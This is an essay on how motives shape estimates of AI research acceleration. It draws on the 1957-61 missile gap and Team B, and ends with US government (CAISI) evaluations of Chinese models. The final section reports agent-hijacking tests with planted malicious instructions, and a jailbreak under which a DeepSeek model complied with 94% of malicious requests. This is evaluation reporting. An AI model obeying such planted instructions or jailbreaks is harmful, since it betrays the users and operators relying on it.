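# Incentives behind alarming and reassuring estimates of AI progress

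## What is being estimated and how a motive can change the answer

Companies that build large AI systems now use those systems to help develop better ones, a practice called AI research automation. So far AI has helped most with engineering tasks such as writing code, running experiments, filtering training data and grading other models' outputs. If this help makes a developer's models improve faster, the better models could then speed up the work again. In the full version of this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the mid-1960s of an "intelligence explosion". In 2026 governments and investors are asking the narrower question of how much AI is currently speeding up AI research.

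Nearly everyone who estimates AI progress gains or loses by the estimate. A developer looking for investors benefits if people believe its research is speeding up, but may suffer if regulators believe it. Groups that campaign for AI safety attract attention when the public is alarmed. A security agency faces serious consequences if it misses a threat, and a rival company would like its competitor's announcement to look like marketing. These incentives don't make any particular claim false, and the people with the largest stake often know the most. The same problem arose in the late 1950s, when American intelligence services argued over how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had (the so-called missile gap) and military budgets depended on the answer.

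### Faster researchers and faster progress

People often confuse labour uplift with the acceleration factor. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers do their own work with AI help. The acceleration factor is how fast a developer's models are improving, divided by how fast they improved in a stated earlier period. Labour uplift is usually much larger, because a good deal of research consists of waiting that AI help does not shorten.

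Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science which says that speeding up some parts of a system helps less and less, because the remaining parts take up a growing share of the time. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of a project's time goes on the researchers' own work and half on waiting for experiments to finish on a fixed stock of chips. If AI makes the researchers four times as fast, the project takes 0.5/4 + 0.5 = 0.625 of its old time, so it moves 1.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast researchers would only make it twice as fast.

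Counts of output are even further from the acceleration factor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that the company's average engineer ships eight times as much code as in earlier years. Anthropic added that this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. A reader who remembers only the eightfold increase will badly misjudge how fast the models are improving.

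An acceleration factor also needs a baseline, and whoever picks the baseline can influence the result. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the definition in Anthropic's safety policy. Progress must run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI rather than extra computing power or other inputs. The same progress would give a larger factor if it were compared with the average earlier rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the earlier period in that comparison was March 2024 to October 2025.

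### What outsiders can and cannot see

An outside observer is anyone who judges a developer's internal progress without belonging to the organization, including an assessor with temporary access. Outside observers include journalists, officials, investors, rival companies, forecasters and safety researchers, and nearly all of them work from evidence that the developers supply. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report (Chan and Huamani, 2026), names AI companies as the main source of details about the technology and its risks. Toner and colleagues found that public knowledge of research automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

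The most obvious gap is the newest models, which researchers at the leading companies often start using for their own work before the public can. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing such a model would help competitors. The shortage of computing power came up in ten interviews, because chips that are serving customers cannot also be used for research. Leaving out unreleased models can directly affect estimates of the acceleration factor. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the rate of progress had not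 changed apart from one jump, but including the company's unreleased models ruled that out.

A second gap in the evidence is how companies use their computing power. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing the compute a company uses for experiments designed mainly by people with the compute it uses for those designed mainly by AI, since the ratio would indicate how far the leadership trusts the AI's research judgment. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) think companies could track how they distribute compute fairly easily, and that outsiders could attempt rough estimates from public sources. But they expect some of these figures to be too commercially sensitive to share with anyone except auditors or government officials.

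The staff have the best view of anyone, but their impressions are still shaky evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and judged that a survey of the company's staff provided little information about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was a problem, and METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. Outside readers could not check the survey either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists it among the non-public evidence on which the company's report substantially relied, along with internal tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

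Public benchmarks only partly fill this gap. Chan and colleagues point out that they mainly cover software engineering, and it is unclear how a better score translates into faster work in a real company. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for proposing research ideas or directing a research programme. Realistic benchmarks would need the codebases and experiment records that companies keep private.

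More data would help, but perhaps less than one would hope, because people can interpret the same facts in opposite ways. *When AI Builds AI* reports that this happened at its July 2025 workshop, which included people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Someone who expects fast progress sees a growing share of automated tasks and infers that the rest will follow. Someone who expects a plateau replies that the automated tasks were the ones that are easy to specify and check, so progress will stall when only the harder ones remain. The evidence therefore allows a wide range of estimates for the speed of automated research. Alarming estimates fall near the top of that range and reassuring ones near the bottom, and either may be right. Because the range is so wide, a motive can shift a speaker's estimate a long way without making it indefensible.

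### Speed and danger

A speed claim is about how fast AI research is going, and a danger claim is about how much harm may follow. A speaker can give a high estimate of speed and a low estimate of danger without contradiction. METR did roughly this in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold here is a level of capability or speed at which a developer has said it will take further measures.

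Inferring danger from the speed of AI progress requires extra assumptions. Participants in the July 2025 workshop disagreed on whether an AI system that excels at AI research would excel at much else. Some thought it obviously would. Others thought that each new field would require costly data and slow trial and error in the real world, so there would be a lag between automation inside the companies and large effects outside them. Someone can therefore accept a high acceleration factor and still doubt that catastrophe is near, or think progress is slow and still worry a great deal about what existing models can do.

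Claims about speed and claims about danger have different audiences, so a motive can affect them differently. Fast progress appeals to investors and low danger appeals to regulators, so a developer may have reason to overstate speed and understate danger in the same document. A safety campaigner has reason to overstate both, so asking only whether a speaker "hypes AI" will not show how their incentives differ.

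### Four routes from motive to estimate

Most crudely, a motive can lead a speaker to give an estimate they don't believe. Proving this requires evidence of their private belief, such as an internal forecast that contradicts the public one. Such evidence is rare, and speakers seldom need to lie when the range of defensible estimates is wide.

In selective disclosure, a motive influences what gets published, even if every published sentence is true. Detecting its effect requires comparing what was published with what was withheld. The most visible form is redaction, the removal of evidence from a report before the public sees it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential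 information that could speed up other developers. If that was the only reason, concern about rivals shaped the disclosure, and readers can't infer from that motive whether the missing evidence would raise or lower their estimates.

A third possibility is that a person's position shapes what they sincerely believe. A researcher at a leading company watches new models succeed every day, talks mostly to colleagues who see the same, and may own shares. Such a person can overestimate the speed of progress in good faith, so penalties for lying will not correct the error.

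Selection produces the same pattern without changing anyone's mind. People who already think AI will soon transform the world apply to AI companies, or to organisations that warn about AI, while sceptics go elsewhere or do not get the job.

Field and colleagues found that academic researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies. Working at a company might have shaped the belief, or the belief might have led people to the company, and these two explanations are hard to tell apart. The company researchers may also have seen better evidence. It would help to know what each person believed before taking the job, and whether the belief changed on leaving it. Selection also affected the study itself. Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 agreed to talk, and ten of those 25 came through recommendations from earlier participants or through contacts from a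 training programme in AI safety.

Identifying a motive is much easier than showing how it affected an estimate. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes METR as having "close ties to the industry it monitors", and mentions Anthropic's coming share offering directly after METR's findings. Both are fair to raise, but neither is evidence that METR's figure would have been different without the ties or the offering. Anyone who thinks it would have been still has to explain how the influence occurred.

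Forecasts can be wrong without any motive. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the length of the software tasks that the best AI model would complete about half the time by the end of the year. Length was measured by the time a human expert would need. The median guess was 24 hours, and the best model at that point managed about five. By early March a newer model had an estimate of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecasts much too conservative, while warning that the new measurement was very noisy (its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours). Cotra was by then working at METR, which studies the risks of advanced AI, so a cynic would have expected the forecasts to be too high.

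Small errors can be harder to classify as motivated or accidental. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer in its February 2026 risk report. The error presumably favoured the company's conclusion that the risk was very low, but people often make such mistakes in spreadsheets, and a single instance can't show whether a motive was involved. Several errors that all favoured the same conclusion would be stronger evidence of one.

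### When one error costs more than the other

Asymmetric blame means being punished more for an error in one direction than for an equal error in the other. It can shift an estimate a long way even when the observer is competent and has no preferred answer, and the size of the shift is easy to derive.

Suppose an observer must report a single number, r. Each unit by which r falls short of the truth costs the observer a, and each unit by which r exceeds the truth costs b. Now raise r slightly. If the truth lies above r, the observer saves a per unit of the increase; if it lies below, the observer pays b more. Raising the report is worthwhile as long as

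a × P(truth above r) > b × P(truth below r).

The expected penalty is smallest when P(truth below r) = a/(a + b), so the best report is the a/(a + b) quantile of what the observer believes. This is the median, the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below, only when the penalties a and b are equal.

Suppose two observers have the same evidence and the same beliefs about a developer's acceleration factor. Their belief is lognormal, meaning that the factor's logarithm follows a bell curve, with a median of 2 and a log standard deviation of 0.4. This gives about two chances in three that the factor lies between 1.3 and 3. If one observer is blamed nine times as much for a miss as for a false alarm, that observer reports the 90th percentile, which is 2 × exp(0.4 × 1.28), or about 3.3. If the other is blamed nine times as much for a false alarm as for a miss, that observer reports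 the 10th percentile, about 1.2. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an observer who is much surer of the answer.

| Blame for underestimating against overestimating | Percentile reported | Report if log standard deviation is 0.4 | Report if log standard deviation is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 90th | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 to 1 | 75th | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Equal | 50th | 2.0 | 2.0 |
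| 1 to 3 | 25th | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 to 9 | 10th | 1.2 | 1.8 |

*All figures are illustrations.*

Better evidence reduces the distortion even if the blame remains just as uneven. Withholding data increases it, so secrecy and the pressure on observers make each other worse.

A threshold strengthens the effect because the observer must answer yes or no. If a is the loss from wrongly denying that a developer has crossed its threshold and b is the loss from wrongly announcing it, announcing has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of a crossing exceeds b/(a + b). An observer who treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm announces a crossing at any probability above 10%, while one with the opposite weighting does so only above 90%. If the threshold is an acceleration factor of 2 and both hold the belief above, the probability is 50%, so the first observer announces a crossing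 and the second denies it.

Reporting a high percentile is not dishonest in itself. An engineer who designs a bridge, for example, should care about the worst plausible load. But a worst-case estimate is misleading when someone reports it as the best guess. A listener who knew the blame ratio and the spread could work backwards from 3.3 to 2. In practice listeners know neither, so they do better to ask which percentile they are hearing.

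### How far to discount an interested claim

When someone profits from making a claim, it is wrong either to ignore the claim or to take it at face value. A listener can calculate the new odds that the claim is true by multiplying the prior odds by the probability that the speaker would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the speaker would make it if it were false.

Suppose a listener is 30% confident that AI has at least doubled a developer's rate of progress, which means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. The developer, which is raising money, then announces the doubling. Suppose the probability that it would do so is 0.9 if the doubling is real and 0.6 if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, so the odds rise to 0.64 and the listener's confidence rises to 39%. The announcement is still evidence for the doubling, though weak. It would lower the listener's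 confidence only if the developer were more likely to make it when it was false than when it was true, and a motive to boast does not normally have that effect.

A statement against interest is a claim that harms the speaker if believed. Suppose the same claim comes from a company that would have to halt a profitable project because of it, and that the company would make the claim with probability 0.5 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false. This company is less forthcoming than the boastful one, but it is 10 times as likely to make the claim if it is true, so the listener's odds rise to 4.3 and their confidence in the claim rises from 30% to 81%. These probabilities, like the earlier ones, are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real developer.

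Whether a claim runs against a company's interest depends on the audience. "Our research has doubled in speed" helps a company that is selling shares but may hurt it with a regulator, and investors and regulators often read the same statement. Checking also changes the ratio. If an assessor with access to the data would expose a false announcement, the chance that the company would make one might fall from 0.6 to 0.1. The announcement would then be strong evidence, even though the company's motive to exaggerate was unchanged.

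Listeners should also update their estimates when a developer says nothing. If a developer would announce a doubling 90% of the time when it had one and 60% of the time when it did not, it would stay quiet 10% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second. A listener who thought a doubling was 30% likely should therefore lower that to about 10% after hearing nothing, unless the developer also has something to gain by keeping quiet.

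## The missile gap: American services estimate Soviet missiles, 1957 to 1961

Between 1957 and 1961 American intelligence services predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads to the United States. American plans called for a slower build-up, and the expected Soviet lead became known as the missile gap. In 1961 the Soviet Union had four ICBMs deployed. The episode is an unusually good test of how motives affect estimates, because services with different budgets to defend estimated the same number from the same evidence, and the correct number later became known. Estimates of AI progress can rarely be checked in this way.

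The services gave their views in National Intelligence Estimates, secret documents that the CIA drafted from every agency's contributions. A service that disagreed could add its own figures and reasons. Howard Stoertz, a CIA official who reviewed the episode in 1968, wrote that the agencies shared all their evidence. His summary appears in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

### The forecasts and the photographs

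The earliest forecasts were fairly good. The former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that from 1954 to March 1957 the services expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In December the services predicted 100 operational missiles by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. They lowered these figures over the next two years, but Stoertz noted that they meant to adjust gradually.

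The table shows what each service later estimated for mid-1961. The February 1960 figures come from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, and most of the August 1960 figures come from an internal memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The June 1961 figures come from the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September figures come from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

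| Date of estimate | Army and Navy | CIA (main text) | State Department | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | about 140 | 140–200 | towards 200 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 50 | 150 | between 150 and 200 | 200 |
| June 1961 | "a few" | 50–100 | 75–125 | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 |

*Soviet ICBM launchers, or missiles on launchers, in mid-1961. The September figures other than the Air Force's are for that month.*

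In February 1960 the Air Force disagreed with the others mainly about the years after mid-1961. It expected 640 missiles on launchers in mid-1963, when the main text had 350 to 450. By August the Army and Navy were dissenting too, with a lower forecast. They expected 200 in mid-1963, while the CIA expected 400 and the Air Force 700. As late as June 1961 the Air Force expected 1,450 launchers by mid-1966. Garthoff reports that Soviet deployment levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965 and did not reach 1,450 until 1971.

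The June 1961 estimate is the most useful of these documents because each service explained how it got from the shared evidence to its own number. Americans had observed about 35 generally successful Soviet test launches since 1957. Nobody had positively identified a launch site away from the test range, and large parts of the Soviet Union remained unsearched. The main text claimed reasonably good evidence for two to four launch complexes, each with several launchers. Its figure of a probable 10 to 15 complexes also rested on "our sense of the tempo of the program" and a judgement about how much had gone undetected.

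The Army and Navy thought a large force would have been hard to miss. The Soviet ICBM weighed 450,000 to 500,000 pounds, about twice as much as the American Atlas, and it depended on railways, so every launch site would be a major building project. In other missile programmes, the Soviet Union had built a trial launch site at the test range before or at the same time as the operational ones, but no trial site for the ICBM appeared until 1960.

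The Air Force drew the opposite conclusion from the failure to find sites. It took Soviet secrecy as a sign of how much the programme mattered, and argued that Americans could expect to identify only a small part of it. It counted 10 to 15 complexes in six areas and was considering about 20 more areas. The Air Force conceded that some of these might prove to be mistakes, but said others would "undoubtedly" replace them. On that reasoning, finding a suspected area empty would hardly lower the estimate.

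The Army and Navy were right to count the empty searches as evidence. Suppose the search had only a 20% chance of identifying any given complex. If there were 3 complexes, the chance of identifying none would be 0.8³, or about 51%. If there were 12, it would be 0.8¹², or about 7%. Even with a poor search, finding nothing would favour the smaller force by about seven to one. This assumes that the search could miss each complex independently. If Soviet concealment was good enough to hide the whole programme at once, as the Air Force suspected, an empty search would be much weaker evidence.

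Satellite photographs settled most of the argument in the summer of 1961. In the September estimate, the analysts listed five confirmed or possible missile complexes, some still under construction. Two of the five were in places nobody had suspected, and many suspected areas turned out to be empty. The analysts now believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the bulky first-generation missiles and wait for a better one. The Air Force cut its figure to about 50, still at least twice anyone else's.

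### Did the budgets drive the numbers?

The Air Force had the clearest financial stake. It operated America's long-range bombers and land-based ICBMs, and a large Soviet force was an argument for buying more of both. Its Strategic Air Command pressed for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, according to the popular historian Gresham. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for a military budget that President Eisenhower was trying to hold down, so a bigger Air Force missile programme threatened their own plans. The CIA and the State Department did not buy missiles.

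If these stakes drove the estimates, the Air Force's should have been the highest, the Army's and Navy's the lowest, and the CIA's somewhere in between. The table shows this order for August 1960 and June 1961, though by September 1961 only the Air Force's estimate still differed from the others. This is evidence for the budget explanation, but there are several problems with it.

One problem with the budget explanation is that the Army and Navy also had reasons to want a high estimate of Soviet missiles. The Navy was building submarines to carry its Polaris missiles, and the more Soviet ICBMs threatened bases on land, the more valuable missiles hidden at sea became. The Army was developing Nike-Zeus, a system for shooting down incoming warheads, which a large Soviet force could have helped justify. The two services' low estimates fit the budget explanation only if rivalry with the Air Force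 mattered more to them than their own missile programmes, which is easy to assume once we know their estimates were low.

The timing is also hard to explain by budget interests. Between February and August 1960 the Army and Navy reduced their estimate for mid-1961 from about 140 missiles to 50, though their budget interests had not changed much. In the meantime, a re-examination of the evidence had still failed to identify an operational launch site beyond the test range. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* describes this re-examination as extensive. The Army argued that much of the evidence consisted of "negative indications" and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

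The State Department had no missiles of its own, but its position was close to the Air Force's. In June 1961, its intelligence director explained that position by arguing that policymakers needed to know the largest force the Soviet Union could have, which might be 200 launchers, as well as the probable one. The argument was reasonable, and the director kept the two figures separate. But the State Department's probable figure was also higher than the CIA's.

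Every agency overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. In August 1960 the Air Force's estimate was 50 missiles higher than the CIA's, which was itself 146 too high. Even the Army and Navy expected more than ten times the actual number. Budget rivalry might explain why the services' estimates differed, but the biggest difficulty with that explanation is that it can't account for an error they all shared.

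A service that bent its figures to suit its budget would probably do so for more than one weapon, so its other estimates offer a further test. The Air Force also overestimated Soviet bombers. According to Garthoff, the other agencies at first accepted its mid-1950s projections of 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 used as tankers. In February 1960 the Air Force forecast 200 heavy bombers and tankers for mid-1964, while the estimate's main text forecast 120 and the Army 75.

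A dispute over Soviet troop numbers in 1960 is even more suggestive. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that the armed forces had 3,624,000 men, well below the American estimate of 4,325,000. When the CIA's director ordered a review, each American service estimated the manpower of its Soviet counterpart, and the combined total was even higher than the original estimate. The CIA then asked the services to justify their figures in detail, and in many cases they couldn't. All of them eventually agreed that Khrushchev's number was substantially correct. Garthoff's fairly innocent explanation is that the Air Force had been counting aircraft and the Navy ships, and neither had paid much attention to people.

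The Air Force's record fits both a budget motive and sincere belief. Its intelligence chief argued repeatedly that the Soviet Union wanted decisive military superiority, and anyone who believed that would expect a large missile force. Officers whose careers centred on strategic bombing may have accepted this view easily. The estimates contain no private Air Force forecast lower than the official one, so deliberate inflation remains unproven.

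Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, thinks the CIA was the agency least influenced by institutional interests. His background may bias him, but the claim is plausible for missile numbers because the CIA did not build missiles. Having no stake still did not make its estimate accurate.

### Why nearly everyone guessed too high

The estimators' own preferred explanation was thin evidence. In a February 1961 briefing note that Stoertz later found, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, said the evidence on Soviet production and deployment was so fragmentary that the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave numbers anyway because the missile was too important to leave out. Ignorance explains why the estimates were so far apart, but on its own it should have produced guesses that were too low about as often as too high.

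A belief about prudence partly drove the estimates up. According to Garthoff, the estimators thought that underestimating the threat could bring disaster, while overestimating it would only bring "over insurance". This is a clear case of asymmetric blame, and with such poor evidence even a moderate imbalance could raise a best guess a lot. Unlike the budget theory, it also accounts for the CIA and the State Department, which feared a surprise attack as much as the Air Force did. The services combined their most likely figures with worst-case assumptions, and readers could not tell how much of each an estimate contained.

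Soviet boasting probably also raised the estimates. In the September 1961 estimate, the analysts wrote that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". Stoertz also mentions Khrushchev's policy statements and private conversations with American officials. All the services heard the same boasts, so the boasts can help explain the shared error but not the disagreement. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile strength, but his figure for manpower, the subject of the troop dispute, was roughly correct, so an analyst who assumed that everything he said was false would also have made mistakes.

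The estimators also reasoned from what the Soviet Union could build and what they thought it needed. In the February 1960 estimate, they calculated how many missiles a Soviet planner would want to destroy the bases of Strategic Air Command. A force of 400 to 500 on launchers in mid-1961 would give very high assurance of severe damage, but it would require a crash programme, and they saw no sign of one. They forecast a substantial but smaller force. In the next estimate, in August, they admitted that such calculations were too sensitive to their assumptions to be reliable, but the CIA's forecast for mid-1961 hardly changed.

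Production capacity was a poor guide as well. In June 1961 the analysts calculated that one efficient plant could have produced 200 to 300 missiles by then. They recognised that the Soviet Union had probably not used its full capacity, but they were starting from a large number and nobody had a good way of deciding how much to subtract. The Army and Navy started from what the search had found, which is probably why they came closest.

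The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". Stoertz, writing for the agency's leadership, said they "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects. His internal admission carries more weight than the milder public version. Even without it, "reasonable" is too generous a description of the 1960 estimates, because the dissents contained a better reading of the same evidence.

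### The forecasts of the 1960s were too low

The missile gap estimates exaggerated the Soviet threat, but the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1974 that American services did not always do so. He tallied official forecasts from the 1960s and found that they had persistently been too low. This counted against the view that American exaggeration was to blame for the arms race. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, recalls that Wohlstetter thought the phrase "arms race" misled as much as it informed.

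Garthoff's later figures from the declassified estimates confirm the pattern. The table shows five longer-range forecasts for which he gives both the prediction and the outcome.

| Date of estimate | Forecast for | ICBM launchers forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | mid-1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
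| October 1965 | mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

In all five cases the actual force was larger than the top of the range. Some of the missiles that Americans counted as ICBMs were aimed at targets in Europe and Asia, but excluding them does not make the forecasts correct. The 1970 count included 80 such missiles, and without them the total would still have been 1,291.

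The analysts held much the same view of Soviet intentions from one year to the next, so the five forecasts are not five independent mistakes. The score also depends on which forecasts are counted. In 1963 the analysts were right about the next two years, and in 1966 their near-term figures were again accurate. The CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates* notes that any such score has to be selective to mean much, and that people will disagree about which estimates were important. Wohlstetter's evidence therefore refutes the claim that the services always guessed high, but it does not show that they always guessed low.

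The low forecasts may have been an overcorrection by analysts who had embarrassed themselves by guessing too high. After 1961, they may well have expected more blame for another false alarm than before. The order of events fits this explanation, and so does the fact that even the Air Force guessed too low. In 1964 it predicted 600 to 900 launchers for mid-1970, more than the main text predicted but far fewer than the actual 1,371. The Air Force still had missiles to buy, and that budget motive may explain why its forecast was higher than those of the other services, but not why it was also too low.

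The evidence for overcorrection is weaker than the story suggests. At the time, the analysts explained their low forecasts by saying that the Soviet Union wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) reported in March 1963 that they saw no sign it was trying to match American numbers. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, the leaders who overthrew Khrushchev in 1964 abandoned his restraint on military spending. The paper criticises the estimators for not recognising how much these leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. That failure is easier to excuse in forecasts from 1963, when analysts could hardly have known that Khrushchev would fall, than in those from 1965 and 1966.

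Memories of the missile gap may have made it easier for analysts to believe that the Soviet Union wanted only a modest missile force, but showing this would take something like internal drafts in which they lowered a forecast for fear of repeating the mistake of 1960. A simpler explanation for the errors in both periods is that analysts misjudged what Soviet planners wanted. In 1960 they assumed the goal was enough missiles to cripple American air bases and guessed too high, while in the mid-1960s they assumed it was a basic deterrent and guessed too low. By then satellites had greatly improved the count of existing launchers, but they could not show how many launchers Soviet leaders would later decide to build.

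### Team B

Garthoff argues that the low forecasts of the 1960s increased the alarm over Soviet missiles in the 1970s. Several hard-line members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the official estimates had become complacent, and proposed that outsiders more sceptical of Soviet aims write a competing estimate from the same data. CIA director William Colby refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. The outside panel became known as Team B.

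Team B's instructions favored one conclusion. The introduction to its report, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), describes the task as deciding "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious and threatening than the official estimates allowed. The members wrote that they had tried to be objective and non-partisan, but nobody had appointed a corresponding team to look for a good case that the threat was smaller.

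Team B concluded that within ten years Soviet leaders might expect enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. Its more specific forecasts were poor. It expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the Soviet Union acquired 235. It predicted a mobile missile defense system, which never appeared. It warned that the Soviet Union might upgrade its SS-20 missiles to intercontinental range, but it did not. When intelligence found no evidence of a new method for detecting submarines, Team B treated the lack of evidence as ominous, much as the Air Force had treated the missing launch sites in 1961. Garthoff found that Team B's corrections to the official estimates on important specific points always made the threat look larger.

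Missile accuracy is the best-documented case. A warhead has to land very close to a missile silo to destroy it, so accuracy determined whether a Soviet first strike could eliminate America's land-based missiles. Engineers measure accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half the warheads fall. Podvig (2008) compared the American estimates with Soviet archives in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*. American intelligence first put the radius for the new multiple-warhead missiles at about 470 metres. After a Team B panel challenged this figure, estimates generally assumed about 400 metres. The radius in the Soviet records is 650 to 700 metres, so the original estimate already overstated Soviet accuracy and the revision overstated it further.

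Improved Soviet missiles began flying in 1977. The Americans credited them with a radius of 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners, using their own test results, put it at 350 to 400 metres. These differences greatly affected the calculations. Podvig estimates that in 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the ability to destroy silos that American intelligence had attributed to it a decade earlier.

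Historians disagree about how much of this Team B caused. Garthoff thinks its direct effect on the official estimates was small and that new evidence caused the changes that seemed to follow its advice. Podvig gives it more influence. Both accept that the official estimates were exaggerated too, so Team B was pushing the estimators further toward an error they were already making. Its broad claim about Soviet intentions is harder to check than its claim about Backfires, and Garthoff accepts that intelligence could never fully settle what those intentions were. The low forecasts of the 1960s had given the panel's sponsors a fair reason to want a second opinion, but they chose people whose opinion they could predict.

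### The trouble with appointed pessimists

In 1978 the political scientist Richard Betts examined the usual remedies for intelligence failure, including worst-case analysis and devil's advocates, people appointed to argue against the prevailing view. He concluded that these remedies either were impractical, because leaders have too little time for them, or created new problems while solving old ones. He also thought that leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. The missile gap gives some support for this, since anyone who read the August 1960 estimate could find the Army's objection in the footnotes.

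A country that relies on worst-case analysis can help to create the threat it overestimates. Garthoff points out that American estimates, and the weapons Americans built because of them, could influence how many weapons the Soviet Union built. This harm is easy to overlook. The estimators of the 1950s thought of overestimation as buying too much insurance, which only wastes money. Underestimating a real threat can still be worse.

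Appointed devil's advocates have a different weakness. They must object whether the prevailing view is right or wrong, so their objection isn't evidence that the view is wrong, and listeners still have to judge the argument. They can, however, bring out an argument that everyone else has missed. Colby proposed appointing one for American intelligence after the surprise of the October 1973 Arab-Israeli war, but the agencies never put the idea into practice, as *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* recounts.

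Sincere dissent can also become predictable. Garthoff reports that the Air Force's objection, that the Soviet Union was seeking decisive superiority, reappeared in most estimates on the subject for the next thirty years. After the first few times, it could hardly have told readers anything new. The Army and Navy's low figure in 1961 deserved more attention, because sixteen months earlier the two services had themselves expected 140 missiles.

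## A US government agency tests Chinese AI models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office that tests AI models at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. It was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Since 2025 it has published evaluations of Chinese models, which officials and commentators use to judge how far China trails the United States. The missile estimators of the 1950s had to guess at weapons they could not find, but CAISI can run the models it judges because the Chinese developers in its reports release open-weight models, which anyone can download and use. Estimates of China's lag in 2026 still ranged from a few weeks to a year.

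### The evaluations from September 2025 to July 2026

The first report compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek trailed on almost all of the 19 benchmarks. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also performed at a similar level to DeepSeek for 35% less on average, even though price was DeepSeek's main selling point.

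The security results were worse. CAISI tested agent hijacking by planting malicious instructions in the material that AI agents were working on. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

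DeepSeek's lag in ability varied widely between tests. Its best model solved 40% of the hacking problems in the Cybench benchmark, against 73.5% for GPT-5, but was less than one point behind on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. CAISI (2025) reprinted these scores in December in an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests but was also far behind in hacking.

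CAISI (2026) reported in May that the new DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. This time DeepSeek's model cost less on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that CAISI considered comparable.

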